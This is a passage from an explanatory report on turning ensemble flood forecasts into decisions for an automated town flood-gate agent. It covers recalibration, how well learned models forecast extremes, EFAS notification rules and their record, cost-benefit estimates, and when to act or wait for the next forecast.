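The simplest recalibration replaces each raw probability with how often the event has happened after that forecast. When two or three runs show a flood, the agent uses 12% instead of 5%. Using Dimitriadis and colleagues' merged groups gives the same kind of correction with less noise. At Niamey, it rained only 12.5% of the time when between 9 and 20 of the 52 runs showed rain (17% to 38%), and 48% of the time when between 21 and 42 did (40% to 81%). Those raw forecasts were mostly too high, while the town's are too low, so a correction from one place can make forecasts worse in another.

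Instead of correcting the probability, the town could lower the threshold and close the gates when two runs show a flood. For a single decision, this has the same effect. Ponzano, Joly and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs*, did this for French vineyards. They set the probability at which growers should protect against frost to the one that would have saved the most in past springs. Correcting the probability seems better for an agent with several possible actions, since one correction works for all of them. It also keeps the council's 5% threshold separate from the correction for the forecast's errors, so engineers can update either without changing the other.

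Recalibration can't add information. If the raw forecast gives 5% both on days with a real danger and on days with almost none, a correction that changes 5% to 12% will give 12% on both. The correction also needs testing on years that weren't used to fit it, because a flexible correction will fit chance patterns in any short record.

### What 50 runs and 20 years of records can't settle

Some precautions are cheap enough to take even when the probability of the hazard is very low. Moving the town's emergency vehicles to high ground might cost 2,000 and prevent 200,000 of damage in a severe flood, which gives a threshold of 1%. Fifty runs give probabilities in steps of 2%, so the raw count can't give a probability of 1%. If the true chance is exactly 1%, there is a 61% probability that none of the 50 runs will show the flood, so an agent that waited for at least one run to show it would usually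 leave the vehicles where they were.

More runs help, although average scores improve little. ECMWF estimates that going from 50 runs to 100 improves one standard score by only 1%, but that scores for the extreme end of the distribution are considerably more sensitive. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve to the runs and read the small probability from its tail. *Making use of the information in ensemble weather forecasts* recommends fitting the curve to past forecast errors as well as to the runs, which would have revealed the town's eighteenfold error. The result still depends on the curve's assumed shape, and river levels often don't follow a bell curve. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) compared small ensembles with a very large one and found that the small ones underestimated extremes even after their tails were fitted with standard statistical methods. For events expected once in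 1,000 days, simply counting runs required nearly all of the large ensemble.

Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of past floods. A one-in-five-year flood gives about four cases in 20 years of records, which is too few for a useful reliability diagram. Four cases are compatible with a true average of anything from one flood every two years to one every 18. If the forecasts caught three of the four, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

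Pooling records from many sites gives more cases, as when Ponzano and colleagues combined data from 20 weather stations around Bordeaux. But one cold night or storm hits neighbouring sites together, so 20 stations over five years provide much less evidence than 100 independent years. Pooling also assumes that the forecasts err in the same way everywhere. If a low bridge makes the town's river back up, that effect can't be detected in records from other rivers.

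Forecasting centres can also rerun today's model on the weather of past decades. This fixes a serious problem with ordinary archives, in which each year's forecasts may come from a different version of the model. Reruns can't increase the number of real floods available for testing, or show how a river behaved before someone built a new embankment. A model that learns from past weather needs to be tested on years after its training data end, because a rerun of 2010 is a poor test of a model trained on 2010. There may be only a few such years.

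### How well learned weather models forecast extremes

Learned weather models find patterns in decades of past data instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, so their probabilities for unprecedented weather may be unreliable. The best recent evidence for heat is fairly reassuring. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested 2022 forecasts for land worldwide, counting a temperature as a record if it beat the local maximum for 1979–2017. Records occurred 48% more often than three-day forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble implied, but only about 3% less often than those from the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2 implied.

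A standard recalibration, fitted to data from 2018 and 2019, overcorrected the physics-based forecasts. Records then occurred 28% less often than forecast, probably because the recalibration used a bell curve that gave too much weight to extreme heat. A correction that helps on ordinary days can therefore distort the probabilities of extreme heat, which matter most. The results cover one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since upgraded its ensemble.

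Forecasts that were well calibrated on average still missed many heat records. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against weather stations, about half of the records were hotter than every run of the learned ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every run of the physics-based one. Part of the gap may arise because a station can be hotter than the surrounding grid square. Still, an agent that used the share of runs in the learned ensembles as its probability would have put the chance of temperatures that high at 0% before about half of the records.

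WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum wasn't necessarily new to it. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test by using records up to 2021 and examining temperatures increasingly far beyond them. All four learned ensembles it tested scored better than ECMWF's for record heat and cold, but their probabilities weren't always accurate. For heat far beyond the old record, two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen gave about two thirds of the probability they should have. The other two gave more than twice what they should have, and ECMWF's ensemble gave eight times what it should have. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. A model trained on the whole globe may also have learned from similar heat elsewhere, so even these cases may not have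 been entirely new to it.

ECMWF's ensemble gave too little probability to records in one study and, oddly, far too much to the most extreme ones in the other. The studies used different thresholds and grids, and mainly relied on different reconstructions of past weather. Wessel and colleagues found about 620,000 record cases in one reconstruction and 800,000 in the other, with only 317,000 in common. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that their choice of reconstruction may have put ECMWF's model at a disadvantage. The town should check forecasts against its own river gauge, because the river's level there determines whether the road floods.

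Evidence on learned river models is more worrying. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten copies of a river-flow model on 269 catchments in western Canada and used the disagreement between copies to measure uncertainty, which is common practice. Errors were about twice as large as the disagreement implied at ordinary flows and about 18 times as large at flows beyond the training record. Sorting cases by observed flow exaggerates the problem somewhat, but when cases were sorted by predicted flow, the ratio still reached about four at the highest flows. Because the error grows faster than the disagreement, the correction has to increase with the flow, and multiplying the disagreement by a constant isn't enough.

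Ten copies of one model share many of the same mistakes, so they form a cruder ensemble than the learned weather forecasts. More elaborate methods can also produce too narrow a spread. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) reports a spread of only 35% to 73% of the typical error in three versions of a learned model of flood depth. In the weather model *Xaurora* (2026), the raw ensemble was narrowest at short lead times, when a flood agent is most likely to act. Recalibration fixed this but barely changed how the maps looked, so a forecaster could easily have missed the fault. A town that feeds a well-calibrated rain forecast into a river model with too narrow a spread will still get poor flood probabilities.

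When damage rises with depth, it isn't enough to check the average frequency of floods above a given level. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose checking separately whether extreme events occur as often as forecast and whether they are as severe as forecast when they do occur; a forecast can pass either check and fail the other.

### Decision calibration

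Another way to check calibration is to compare the expected cost of the agent's chosen action, calculated from the forecast, with the cost its owner actually pays. The forecast is decision-calibrated if the two match on average, and the difference between their averages is the cost gap. On days when two runs show a flood, the town's agent leaves the gates open at an expected cost of 16,000. If floods follow on 12% of those days, the actual cost averages 48,000, and the cost gap is 32,000.

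The town also has to look at the total cost, because a small gap doesn't prove that the decisions are good. An agent that closed the gates every day would have no gap, since each closure costs 20,000 as expected, but it would spend 20 million over 1,000 wet-season days.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, compared two 50-member ensembles for Europe in 2021, ECMWF's physics-based one and the learned ArchesWeatherGen, up to 15 days ahead. They invented cost functions for three tasks: farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, officials deciding whether to start heat protection, and wind-farm operators choosing how much power to promise, with a penalty for delivering less.

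The two systems performed similarly on temperature by the usual accuracy measures, but the difference in their costs varied by task. For frost, the learned model did better for crops that die only at low temperatures, but its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive crops. For heat, it did better when the danger temperature was high, and its advantage was larger around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. For wind power, the differences were small. One day ahead, the learned model was slightly less accurate by the usual score but led to slightly lower costs.

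Two features of the design make it hard to say how much of this is due to calibration. First, the study compared each system with a different reconstruction of the weather, and Wessel and colleagues found that the choice of reconstruction can change rankings. Second, the study calculated the gap for each forecast before averaging, so errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated 4% forecast then has a gap, because the town's expected loss is 16,000 but its actual loss is either nothing or 400,000.

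The finding that rankings depend on the task is better supported by other work. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compared ECMWF's physics-based and learned single forecasts. In some southern European cities, the physics-based forecast was worth more when protection was cheap relative to the loss, and the learned one was worth more when protection was expensive. The town should therefore test the candidates on its own gates.

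### Replaying the rule on old forecasts

A back-test shows what the agent's rule would have cost in past years. The town can run the test in six steps.

1. Freeze the rule. Write down the event, the threshold, the lead time, the recalibration, and the costs and losses before looking at the test years.
2. Replay the archived forecasts in order, giving the agent only what it would have had at the time. Keep the days when a forecast came late or not at all.
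3. Add up the total expense, including every closure and all the flood damage that the gates didn't prevent.
4. Work out the expense of always closing, never closing and following the base rate. A separate base rate for each month makes a harder test than a single one for the whole year.
5. Give an uncertainty range. Draw whole seasons at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the saving several thousand times. Drawing single days would break up wet spells and make the range too narrow.
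6. Repeat the test whenever the provider updates the forecast model, on reruns of the new version if they exist.

With the hit rate of 0.8 and false alarm rate of 0.03 used earlier, the agent saves about 5.5 million over 1,000 wet-season days compared with never closing the gates. The standard deviation of that saving is about 1.5 million if the days are independent, and more if floods cluster. The rule is clearly worth using, but the records couldn't distinguish it from another rule that saved 5 million.

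Ponzano and colleagues ran a test of this kind for vineyards near Bordeaux. They replayed forecasts from a 35-member ensemble for the five springs from 2019 to 2023 and added up the cost per hectare of sprinklers and lost grapes. Never protecting the vines cost the most. Acting on the ensemble cost less than acting on a single forecast, but more than acting on a perfect forecast would have. They chose the thresholds and calculated the expenses on the same five springs, which probably makes the ensemble look better than it would in other years. A town that tries twenty thresholds and reports the cheapest makes the same mistake. It can avoid this by choosing the threshold on some years and calculating the expense on others. Five years were also too few for a stable base rate for frost, so Ponzano and colleagues used 30 years of observations to estimate it.

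### Judging the rule after a flood

The agent will eventually leave the gates open on a day when the street floods. At the same hit rate, it misses an average of four floods in 1,000 wet-season days, so a 180-day season has about an even chance of at least one miss. In about one season in 18, the agent will catch no floods and will close the gates needlessly a few times. A councillor who looked only at that season would wrongly conclude that the town should scrap the rule.

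Total losses are especially erratic for rare events. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that as events become very rare, the standard deviation of the total loss, divided by its average, approaches one over the square root of the expected number of events. That ratio is 10% with 100 expected floods and 50% with four, so it is hard to judge a rule for severe floods even from 20 years of records. Stephenson also finds that the rule with the lowest average loss isn't the best protection against a disastrous total. In his example, the lowest average loss came at a false alarm rate of 8%, and the lowest extreme loss at 23%. A council that fears a ruinous season should also check the rule's losses in the worst seasons of the back-test.

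A single flood is some evidence that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Suppose the town's engineers are 90% sure that forecasts of 3% are calibrated, and the only alternative is that floods follow 10% of them. One flood after such a forecast should lower their confidence to about 73%. If floods followed three of ten such forecasts, made on separate occasions, the evidence would be much stronger, because that would happen only about 3 times in 1,000 if the forecasts were calibrated.

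Reviewing only the floods would also bias the town towards closing the gates too often, because an agent that closed them every day would pass every review. Van Velthoven and colleagues point to the same problem in weather research, where scoring forecasts only on the extremes that occurred can favour models that predict extremes too often. The town should review the dry days just as carefully, including those when the agent closed the gates.

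A missed flood is still a good reason to check the log. If the forecast was 3% and the agent followed its rule, the flood is one more data point for the next reliability diagram. If a gauge had failed or the agent was using last year's damage figures, the town should fix that fault, which would have needed fixing even without the flood.

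## What ensemble flood forecasts have achieved when used for decisions

A back-test shows what the town's agent would have saved if its gates had always closed on command. Most flood forecasts go to people, so the benefit depends on whether those people act. One of the longest records of such forecasts comes from the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), part of the European Union's Copernicus emergency service. EFAS began producing ensemble flood forecasts in 2005 and became fully operational in 2012. It forecasts rivers across Europe twice a day and, when a flood looks likely enough, emails national and regional authorities, who then decide whether to warn the public or prepare defences.

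### How EFAS decides to send a notification

Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues (2023) set out the rule of the time in *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications*. EFAS sent a notification when a forecast met four conditions:

- The river drained more than 2,000 km² at that point.
- The flood was 48 to 240 hours away.
- At least one of two single-run forecasts exceeded the river's five-year flood level.
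- At least one of two ensembles gave a 30% or higher chance of exceeding that level, in three or more consecutive forecasts.

The five-year flood level is the flow that the river exceeds about once every five years on average. EFAS calculates it from its own model's simulation of past decades, because many rivers have no long gauge record. If the model overestimates a river's flow by 20%, the forecast and the flood level will both be about 20% too high, so the errors largely cancel when the two are compared.

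Requiring three forecasts in a row delays notifications. With two forecasts a day, the third comes at least 24 hours after the first, so a flood first forecast three days ahead leads to a notification only two days ahead.

EFAS planned a revised rule for August 2024. The version in ECMWF's guide to the February 2026 release does not require consecutive forecasts. It works in five steps.

1. Run the river model with each weather forecast and find the share of runs above the five-year level. A single-run forecast counts as either 0 or 100%.
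2. Average these shares into one total probability, giving more weight to the weather forecasts with the better record at that lead time.
3. Find the start of the event, which is when half of the combined forecast exceeds the five-year level.
4. Send a formal notification if the start is more than 48 hours and less than 7 days away and the catchment is larger than 1,000 km².
5. Send only one notification per event, to every partner authority in the river basin. After that, the partners have to follow the forecast themselves.

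The weights in step 2 come from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. As ECMWF explains, each forecast's weight is

*w* = BS⁻⁷ / (sum of BS⁻⁷ over all the forecasts).

Weighting each forecast by the inverse seventh power of its Brier score strongly favours the best forecast. A forecast with a Brier score 20% higher (worse) than another's gets about 28% as much weight (1/1.2⁷ ≈ 0.28). ECMWF's own ensemble gets the most weight, and its share grows with lead time.

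Suppose ECMWF's ensemble has a weight of 60%, a second ensemble has 20%, and two single runs have 10% each. If a flood appears in half the runs in the first ensemble, 40% of those in the second, and one of the single runs, the total probability is 30% + 8% + 10% = 48%. That is just below the threshold for a formal notification, but an officer on duty could still send an informal one, for which the threshold is usually 40%.

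EFAS uses different thresholds for other messages. *European Flood Awareness System Flash Flood Products* (Sprokkereef, 2026) gives the rule for flash floods on small rivers, and ECMWF gives the rule for "pre-tasking", a request to prepare satellite mapping of an area before the flood arrives.

| Message | Event | Probability | Start of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notification | Five-year flood, catchment over 1,000 km² | At least 50% | 2 to 7 days ahead |
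| Informal notification | Five-year flood | At least 40% | Can be less than 2 days ahead |
| Flash-flood notification | Five-year runoff, catchment under 1,000 km² | At least 30% | Up to 48 hours ahead |
| Satellite pre-tasking | Twenty-year flood | Over 50% | Generally within 24 to 36 hours |

The town's agent shouldn't wait for a formal notification before it closes the gates. In this example's illustrative figures, the street behind them floods three or four times in a typical wet season, while EFAS's rule concerns a flood that comes about once in five years. Even for a flood that size, a 50% threshold would be wrong for many precautions. The town's emergency vehicles, for example, are worth moving at a probability of 1%. An agent that followed the rule could leave them in place at 49%, accepting an average loss of 98,000 to save 2,000. EFAS's partners can also see the probabilities, which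 an agent needs for decisions like these.

### How well the early forecasts matched floods

In *The european flood alert system EFAS*, Bartholmes, Thielen and colleagues (2009) tested the forecasts made from January 2005 to February 2007 for every stretch of river in the system that drained at least 4,000 km². They counted an event when the flow exceeded the level the river stays below on 99% of days. More severe floods were too rare in that period to give meaningful results.

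The "observed" flows in the test were also simulated. Gauge readings weren't available for every stretch of the river, so the team ran the river model with measured weather and treated the result as the truth. The test therefore measures how much the weather forecasts degraded the river forecast, but not how well the model matched the real river, so an agent that controls a real gate should expect larger errors.

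The raw probabilities were too high. When all 51 runs of the ensemble exceeded the level, the event followed about 80% of the time, and when 48 did, less than 60% of the time. Skill also varied between rivers, from good on the lower Elbe to close to zero, or worse than using the base rate, on the middle Danube and the Tisza.

Requiring a signal on two consecutive days cut false alerts by up to 70%. It also lost some hits when the rule needed only about 5 of the 51 runs. The loss from the extra day was negligible when the rule needed more than 15 runs, but the rule was already missing more than half of the events at that level.

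Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Suppose a two-day requirement prevented 70 needless closures but caused the town to miss 5 more floods. The town would save 1.4 million on closures but lose 1.9 million to the floods, because closing the gates would have saved 380,000 each time. The requirement would suit a user with a high cost-loss ratio much better.

More usefully, the two-day test also showed that if at least 20 runs had shown the event in the previous forecast, its chance three days ahead was around 30%, whether the current forecast had 1 run showing it or 25. The latest count alone was a poor guide. ECMWF usually advises relying on the latest probability, which makes sense for calibrated forecasts, but these forecasts were not calibrated. An agent can use the previous count without waiting for confirmation, by including it when recalibrating today's probability.

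EFAS's human forecasters did better than the mechanical test suggested. Bartholmes and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 80% for the alerts actually sent to authorities, apparently the share that were followed by floods. They attribute this to the forecasters' growing experience and their decision to send fewer alerts. The success rate doesn't count missed floods, and sending fewer alerts may have increased their number.

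Later records are incomplete. In the feedback available in 2024, partners had reported back on only 23% of formal notifications, and floods had followed about 65% of those. If floods followed all of the other notifications, the true share would be 92%, and if they followed none, it would be 15%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but we can't tell from this feedback whether 50% is a good threshold. Casado Rodríguez says in *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications* that formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm, and that they are more accurate for larger catchments and shorter lead times.

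### What the F-beta score assumes about costs

To find a better rule, Casado Rodríguez and colleagues assembled forecasts for more than 2,300 river points and identified 1,327 floods between October 2020 and October 2022. They again identified floods by running the river model with measured weather. Many points were on the same rivers, so the sample contained far fewer than 1,327 independent floods. The team considered removing closely related points but kept them because it had so little data, according to *EFAS skill assessment*, the project's code repository.

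The team tried four ways of combining the weather forecasts, along with different probability thresholds and requirements for repeated signals. It compared them using the F-beta score:

*F* = (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms].

A perfect rule scores 1. The formula omits correct rejections, so thousands of quiet days can't hide the misses as they did in Finley's tornado record. With β = 1, the score gives equal weight to the hit rate and the share of alarms that are right. A lower β puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. EFAS used 0.8 when it chose the current rule, because too many false alarms could undermine trust in the system.

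At β = 0.8, the formula multiplies misses by 0.64 and false alarms by 1, so a false alarm seems to count for more than a miss. But every miss is also a lost hit. Turning a miss into a hit adds 1.64 to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, while avoiding a false alarm only takes 1 off the bottom. For small changes, avoiding one miss therefore raises the score as much as avoiding

(1 + β² − *F*) / *F*

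false alarms. If the score is 0.5, one miss is worth about 2.3 false alarms. The town's figures make a missed flood worth 19 needless closures.

By the same algebra, if the forecasts are calibrated and their best possible F-beta score is *F*, the threshold that maximises the score is *F*/(1 + β²). At β = 0.8, a best score of 0.5 gives a threshold of about 30%, and a best score of 0.82 gives 50%. Better forecasts therefore raise the threshold even when costs stay the same, which can't happen under the cost-loss rule. With a best score of 0.5, β would have to be 3 to give the town's 5% threshold.

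EFAS can't know what each of its users would pay to prepare, and Bartholmes and colleagues note that the data for a cost-benefit analysis didn't exist at the European scale. But somebody still has to pick β, and that choice is a judgment about costs, which is easy to overlook because β looks like a technical setting.

Users' tolerance for false alarms influenced the flash-flood rule more openly. ECMWF tested probability thresholds against flash floods from 2022, using reports from partners, a database of events and simulated river flows. When false alarms and missed floods were weighted equally, the best threshold for a five-year event was 10–20%. Partners had complained about false alarms, so the team also tried β = 0.7, which gives false alarms more weight. This raised the best threshold for the second day ahead from 10% to 20%. The team still recommended 30%, which scored slightly lower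 and missed more floods, because it judged that partners wouldn't accept the number of false alarms at 20%.

EFAS issued 1,517 flash-flood notifications in 2025. Sprokkereef reports that 83% of partners in that year's survey rated the notifications' added value as high or very high, the best result since 2017, though partners also reported misses and false alarms. The survey is an encouraging sign that partners trust the notifications, but it can't show how much damage the notifications prevented.

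### What happened after the notifications in 2021 and 2023

In July 2021, floods killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) sent its first notifications on 10 July, four days before the worst of the flooding. By 14 July it had sent more than 25 for parts of the Rhine and Meuse basins. The early warning was successful at the scale of those basins.

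More than 130 of the deaths were in the valley of the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine that drains only about 900 km². That area was below the 2,000 km² minimum for a formal notification, and it would also be below the present minimum of 1,000 km². Officials in the valley couldn't learn from a notification about the Rhine basin which streets would flood. The district did not order people near the river to leave until about 11 p.m. on 14 July, when the water had already reached villages upstream.

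Lowering the size limit again would probably add errors as well as useful warnings, because forecasts are less accurate for smaller catchments. For a river the size of the Ahr, EFAS now relies mainly on flash-flood notifications, which come at most 48 hours ahead. A local agent would need a forecast for its own river and a plan it could carry out within that time.

PreventionWeb's *European flood awareness system* summarises a technical review of how the system (EFAS) performed during the December 2023 and January 2024 floods in northern Germany, which were on larger rivers including the Weser, Aller and Leine. EFAS issued 17 notifications, of which 11 were formal, 5 informal and 1 for a flash flood. The review found that overall performance was good, but that accuracy and lead time could improve on some rivers. It also found "some inaccuracies" in how staff had applied the notification procedure,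 and recommended more streamlined procedures for complex floods over large areas.

Software that applied the formal rule would avoid some of those procedural mistakes. It couldn't easily replace the officer's judgment behind the 5 informal notifications, nearly a third of the total. Software could reasonably send every notification that meets the formal rule and show a person the cases that narrowly miss it.

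Forecasts also prompted some help. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Flood in Lower Saxony region, Germany (2023-12-24)* (2026), Copernicus received a request for satellite flood maps on 24 December because floods were forecast in the region. Germany asked its European partners for flood barriers on 30 December. GDACS (2024), a disaster-alert service, reports that Germany accepted barriers and a team of 39 responders, and shows a 400-metre double barrier protecting the village of Thören.

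Forecasts and aid were both used in the same flood, but the sequence doesn't show that an EFAS notification led to the barrier. Germany has its own flood forecasters, and by 30 December officials could see the water. Crediting EFAS with the benefit would require knowing what the officials would have done without it.

### The estimate of €400 saved for every euro spent

Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues (2015) estimated in *The monetary benefit of early flood warnings in Europe* that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) returns about €400 for every euro invested. They calculated this from past flood damage and an assumed response to warnings, since no one had measured what the warnings saved.

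In the study's main test case, floods caused an average of €3.3 billion of damage a year in Europe. Acting on early warnings was assumed to prevent 32.85% of the damage, which would save about €1.09 billion a year if EFAS warned of every flood. In a replay of forecasts for 2012 and 2013, EFAS warned of 55% of floods, which reduces the saving to about €607 million a year. Ten years of development cost about €20 million, and contracts for the operational centres cost €21.8 million. With future savings discounted, the estimated return over 20 years was €159 per euro spent.

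Other assumptions gave very different returns. When calculated from a map of potential flood damage instead of reported losses, the 20-year return was €988 per euro if Europe had no flood defences and €13 if its defences already held back a 100-year flood. The €400 in the paper's summary is therefore better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on people acting on the warnings. Pappenberger and colleagues assumed that national authorities treat every EFAS warning as an operational message and that the response is as good as the response to a local warning. They also broke down the savings by type of action.

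| Action taken after the warning | Damage avoided | Return per euro over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating flood defences | 32% | €155 |
| Moving belongings and vehicles | 5.7% | €28 |
| Clearing watercourses | 0.9% | €4 |
| Community defences | 0.36% | €2 |
| Temporary protection for single buildings | 0.0036% | €0.02 |

Almost all of the €159 comes from operating flood defences, such as closing gates and putting up barriers. This is promising for the town's agent, because operating a gate is the part of the response that software can do most directly. It also means the estimate would fall to almost nothing if the places EFAS warns had no defences to operate, or if their operators would have acted on a national forecast anyway.

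The calculation attributes the whole saving to EFAS, although most European countries have their own short-range flood forecasts. If EFAS were responsible for only a tenth of the saving (an illustrative share), the return would fall to about €16 per euro. A 1% share would still cover the system's own costs.

A more serious omission is the cost of responding, which Pappenberger and colleagues treated as negligible. In their replay, EFAS raised about 14 alerts a year and floods followed only about 5 of them, a false alarm ratio of 67%. If authorities prepared fully each time, the saving of €607 million would be about €43 million per alert, which probably exceeds the cost of most preparations. A tenth of that saving would be only about €4 million per alert, and a large deployment of temporary barriers could use up much of it. EFAS very likely repays its running costs, but its value after subtracting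 the cost of responding is much less certain.

The return on flood forecasting also depends on how often floods occur. Pappenberger and colleagues cite estimated benefit-to-cost ratios of 500 to 1 in Bangladesh and 176 to 1 in Thailand, but 0.93 to 1 in Sri Lanka, where floods were less frequent and the system would have lost money.

### Paying people before the flood

Aid agencies can avoid some of the uncertainty about the response by agreeing in advance on the event, the forecast threshold and the payment it releases. The decision then resembles the agent's gate rule, and nobody has to argue about the forecast as the river rises.

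In July 2020, the World Food Programme used this approach in Bangladesh. When forecasts for the Jamuna river passed preset levels, it sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. The economist Ashley Pople and her co-authors compared recipients with households the programme had meant to pay but couldn't for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better and had lost fewer assets.

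This is stronger evidence of benefit than the European estimate, because it comes from measuring what happened to people and includes a comparison group. But the groups weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The study also compared people who received cash with people who received none. It shows that the payments helped, but the same money a few weeks later might have brought much of the same benefit. To isolate the value of the forecast, an agency would have to pay one group before the flood and a similar group the same amount afterwards.

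A false alarm also wastes less money when an agency pays poor households than when the town closes its gates. The town loses the whole 20,000. The families keep the agency's payment, though the agency may have less left for the next flood. The cost in the cost-loss ratio is therefore smaller than the payment itself, which justifies a lower threshold.

### What learned flood models have added

Learned models have improved the forecasts available for such decisions. Google's global river model, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as Copernicus's global system identified them on the day. Many of the rivers it covers have no gauges. A few extra days could allow time to move vehicles or send money as well as close a gate. In 2025, EFAS added ECMWF's learned weather model to its inputs, according to ECMWF.

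Other results are more mixed. *AIFL* (2026) describes a learned model that forecasts daily river flow worldwide, tested on 2,003 river basins. When the weather forecast was more than five days old, the model was less accurate than predicting each river's average flow. EFAS's rule extends to seven days, so a model like this would be weak at the longest lead times. But the flood test was strict, because a flood that was forecast for Tuesday and came on Wednesday counted as both a false alarm and a miss, even though the warning would probably still have been useful to the town's agent.

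*AIFL* also gives a single forecast instead of an ensemble. An agent couldn't compare that forecast with a 5% threshold until someone had used *AIFL*'s past errors to estimate a probability.

*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) presents a learned model that produces a 12-run ensemble. The model maps the probability of floods of different sizes one to five days ahead, with the Central European floods of September 2024 and the Spanish floods of October 2024 as examples. The reference maps come from EFAS's own simulation, so a close match would show that the model can reproduce EFAS, which may be wrong about a particular river. With only 12 runs, a single run that shows a flood gives a raw probability of about 8%, which is already above the town's threshold.

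These tests measure forecast skill. Showing a benefit would require comparing the actions and losses of similar towns with and without the new forecasts. A town could begin by running a learned model alongside its existing forecast for a few seasons and recording the days when the agent would have acted differently. If the agent would have made the same decisions with either forecast, the new model's better scores do not improve how the town operates its gates.

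## Choosing between acting now, waiting and taking a smaller step

On Monday the town's flood agent receives a forecast giving a 15% chance of flooding on Thursday. This is three times the 5% threshold for closing the gates, but the gates take only two hours to close. (All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.) Closing them on Monday would block the road for about three extra days. The agent should wait until Wednesday night, when it will have a better forecast and, if it still needs to close the gates, can block the road for less time.

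The rule *p* > *C*/*L* compares acting with never acting. It leaves out the option of waiting for the next forecast and deciding then. Waiting is clearly right when acting later costs no more and works just as well. The choice is harder when delay makes protection more expensive, for example because a crew needs overtime pay.

### A two-day example

Suppose an unprotected flood causes a loss of 100, protection costs 10 today or 15 tomorrow, and today's forecast puts the probability of a flood at 0.2. The average loss without protection is 20, so protecting today for 10 is better than doing nothing. Whether it is also better than waiting depends on what tomorrow's forecast could be.

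| Tomorrow's forecast | Cost of acting tomorrow | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (one chance in three) or 0 | 15 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.25 or 0.15 (equally likely) | 15 | 15 | Act today |
| 0.6 (one chance in three) or 0 | 40 | 13.3 | Act today |

In the first case, tomorrow's forecast will nearly settle the matter. The agent pays 15 one time in three and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. In the second case, the new forecast hardly helps. At 0.25 the agent pays 15 to act, and at 0.15 it expects to lose 15 whether or not it acts. In the third case, the forecast is as informative as in the first, but acting late costs too much. If the forecasts are calibrated, tomorrow's must average today's probability. That average is 0.2 in every row, so the agent can't use today's probability to distinguish the cases.

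The agent can sometimes choose between acting today and waiting without knowing how the forecast might change. Even with a perfect forecast tomorrow, it would need protection 20% of the time, so waiting costs at least 0.2 × 15 = 3 on average. Waiting costs at most 15, because the agent can always act tomorrow. The agent should therefore act today if that costs less than 3 and wait if it costs more than 15. Between those figures, the choice depends on how much the forecast may change.

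On average, waiting also costs no more than doing nothing, which costs *pL*. The prospect of a better forecast can therefore raise the threshold for acting today but can't lower it.

The agent should also allow for the chance that it won't be able to act tomorrow. A power cut could stop the motors, and power cuts are most likely when the storm is worst. If the agent can't act in a fraction *g* of the cases where tomorrow's forecast is 0.6, the average cost of waiting in the first row rises from 5 to 5 + 15*g*. Waiting still has a lower average cost than acting today if *g* is below 1/3.

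### The extended cost-loss model

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extended the cost-loss model to two forecasts. Let *C*₂ be the cost of acting today and *C*₁ the higher cost of acting tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent will follow the ordinary rule and act if the probability is above *C*₁/*L*. Today's choice depends on two quantities:

- *p*′ is the chance, judged today, that tomorrow's probability will be above *C*₁/*L*.
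- *p̂* is the chance of a flood if tomorrow's probability turns out to be below it.

Waiting costs *C*₁ if the agent acts tomorrow, and *L* if it doesn't act and the flood comes. The agent should therefore act today when

*C*₂ < *p*′*C*₁ + (1 − *p*′)*p̂L*.

In the first row of the example, *p*′ is 1/3 and *p̂* is 0, which gives 5. In the second row, *p*′ is 1/2 and *p̂* is 0.15, which gives 7.5 + 7.5 = 15.

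In practice, tomorrow's forecast can take more than two values. When forecast errors follow a bell curve, Jewson and colleagues calculate *p*′ and *p̂* in four steps.

1. Use past forecasts to find the standard deviation of the error at each lead time, *s*₂ for today's forecast and *s*₁ for tomorrow's.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the change between the two forecasts, √(*s*₂² − *s*₁²). This assumes that the size and direction of the change give no clue to the error that remains. If they did, the forecasters could have used that clue to improve tomorrow's forecast.
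3. Simulate thousands of possible forecasts for tomorrow, centred on today's.
4. Turn each one into a probability of flooding. The share above *C*₁/*L* is *p*′, and the average probability among the rest is *p̂*.

Suppose the town can protect a second street with a temporary barrier. The barrier costs 20,000 if the town books the crew today and 30,000 if it books tomorrow, and it would prevent 400,000 of damage in a flood. The chance of a flood is 15%, and the error in today's forecast of the peak has a standard deviation of 1 m.

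| Standard deviation of tomorrow's error | *p*′ | *p̂* | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 41% | 1.7% | about 16,300 |
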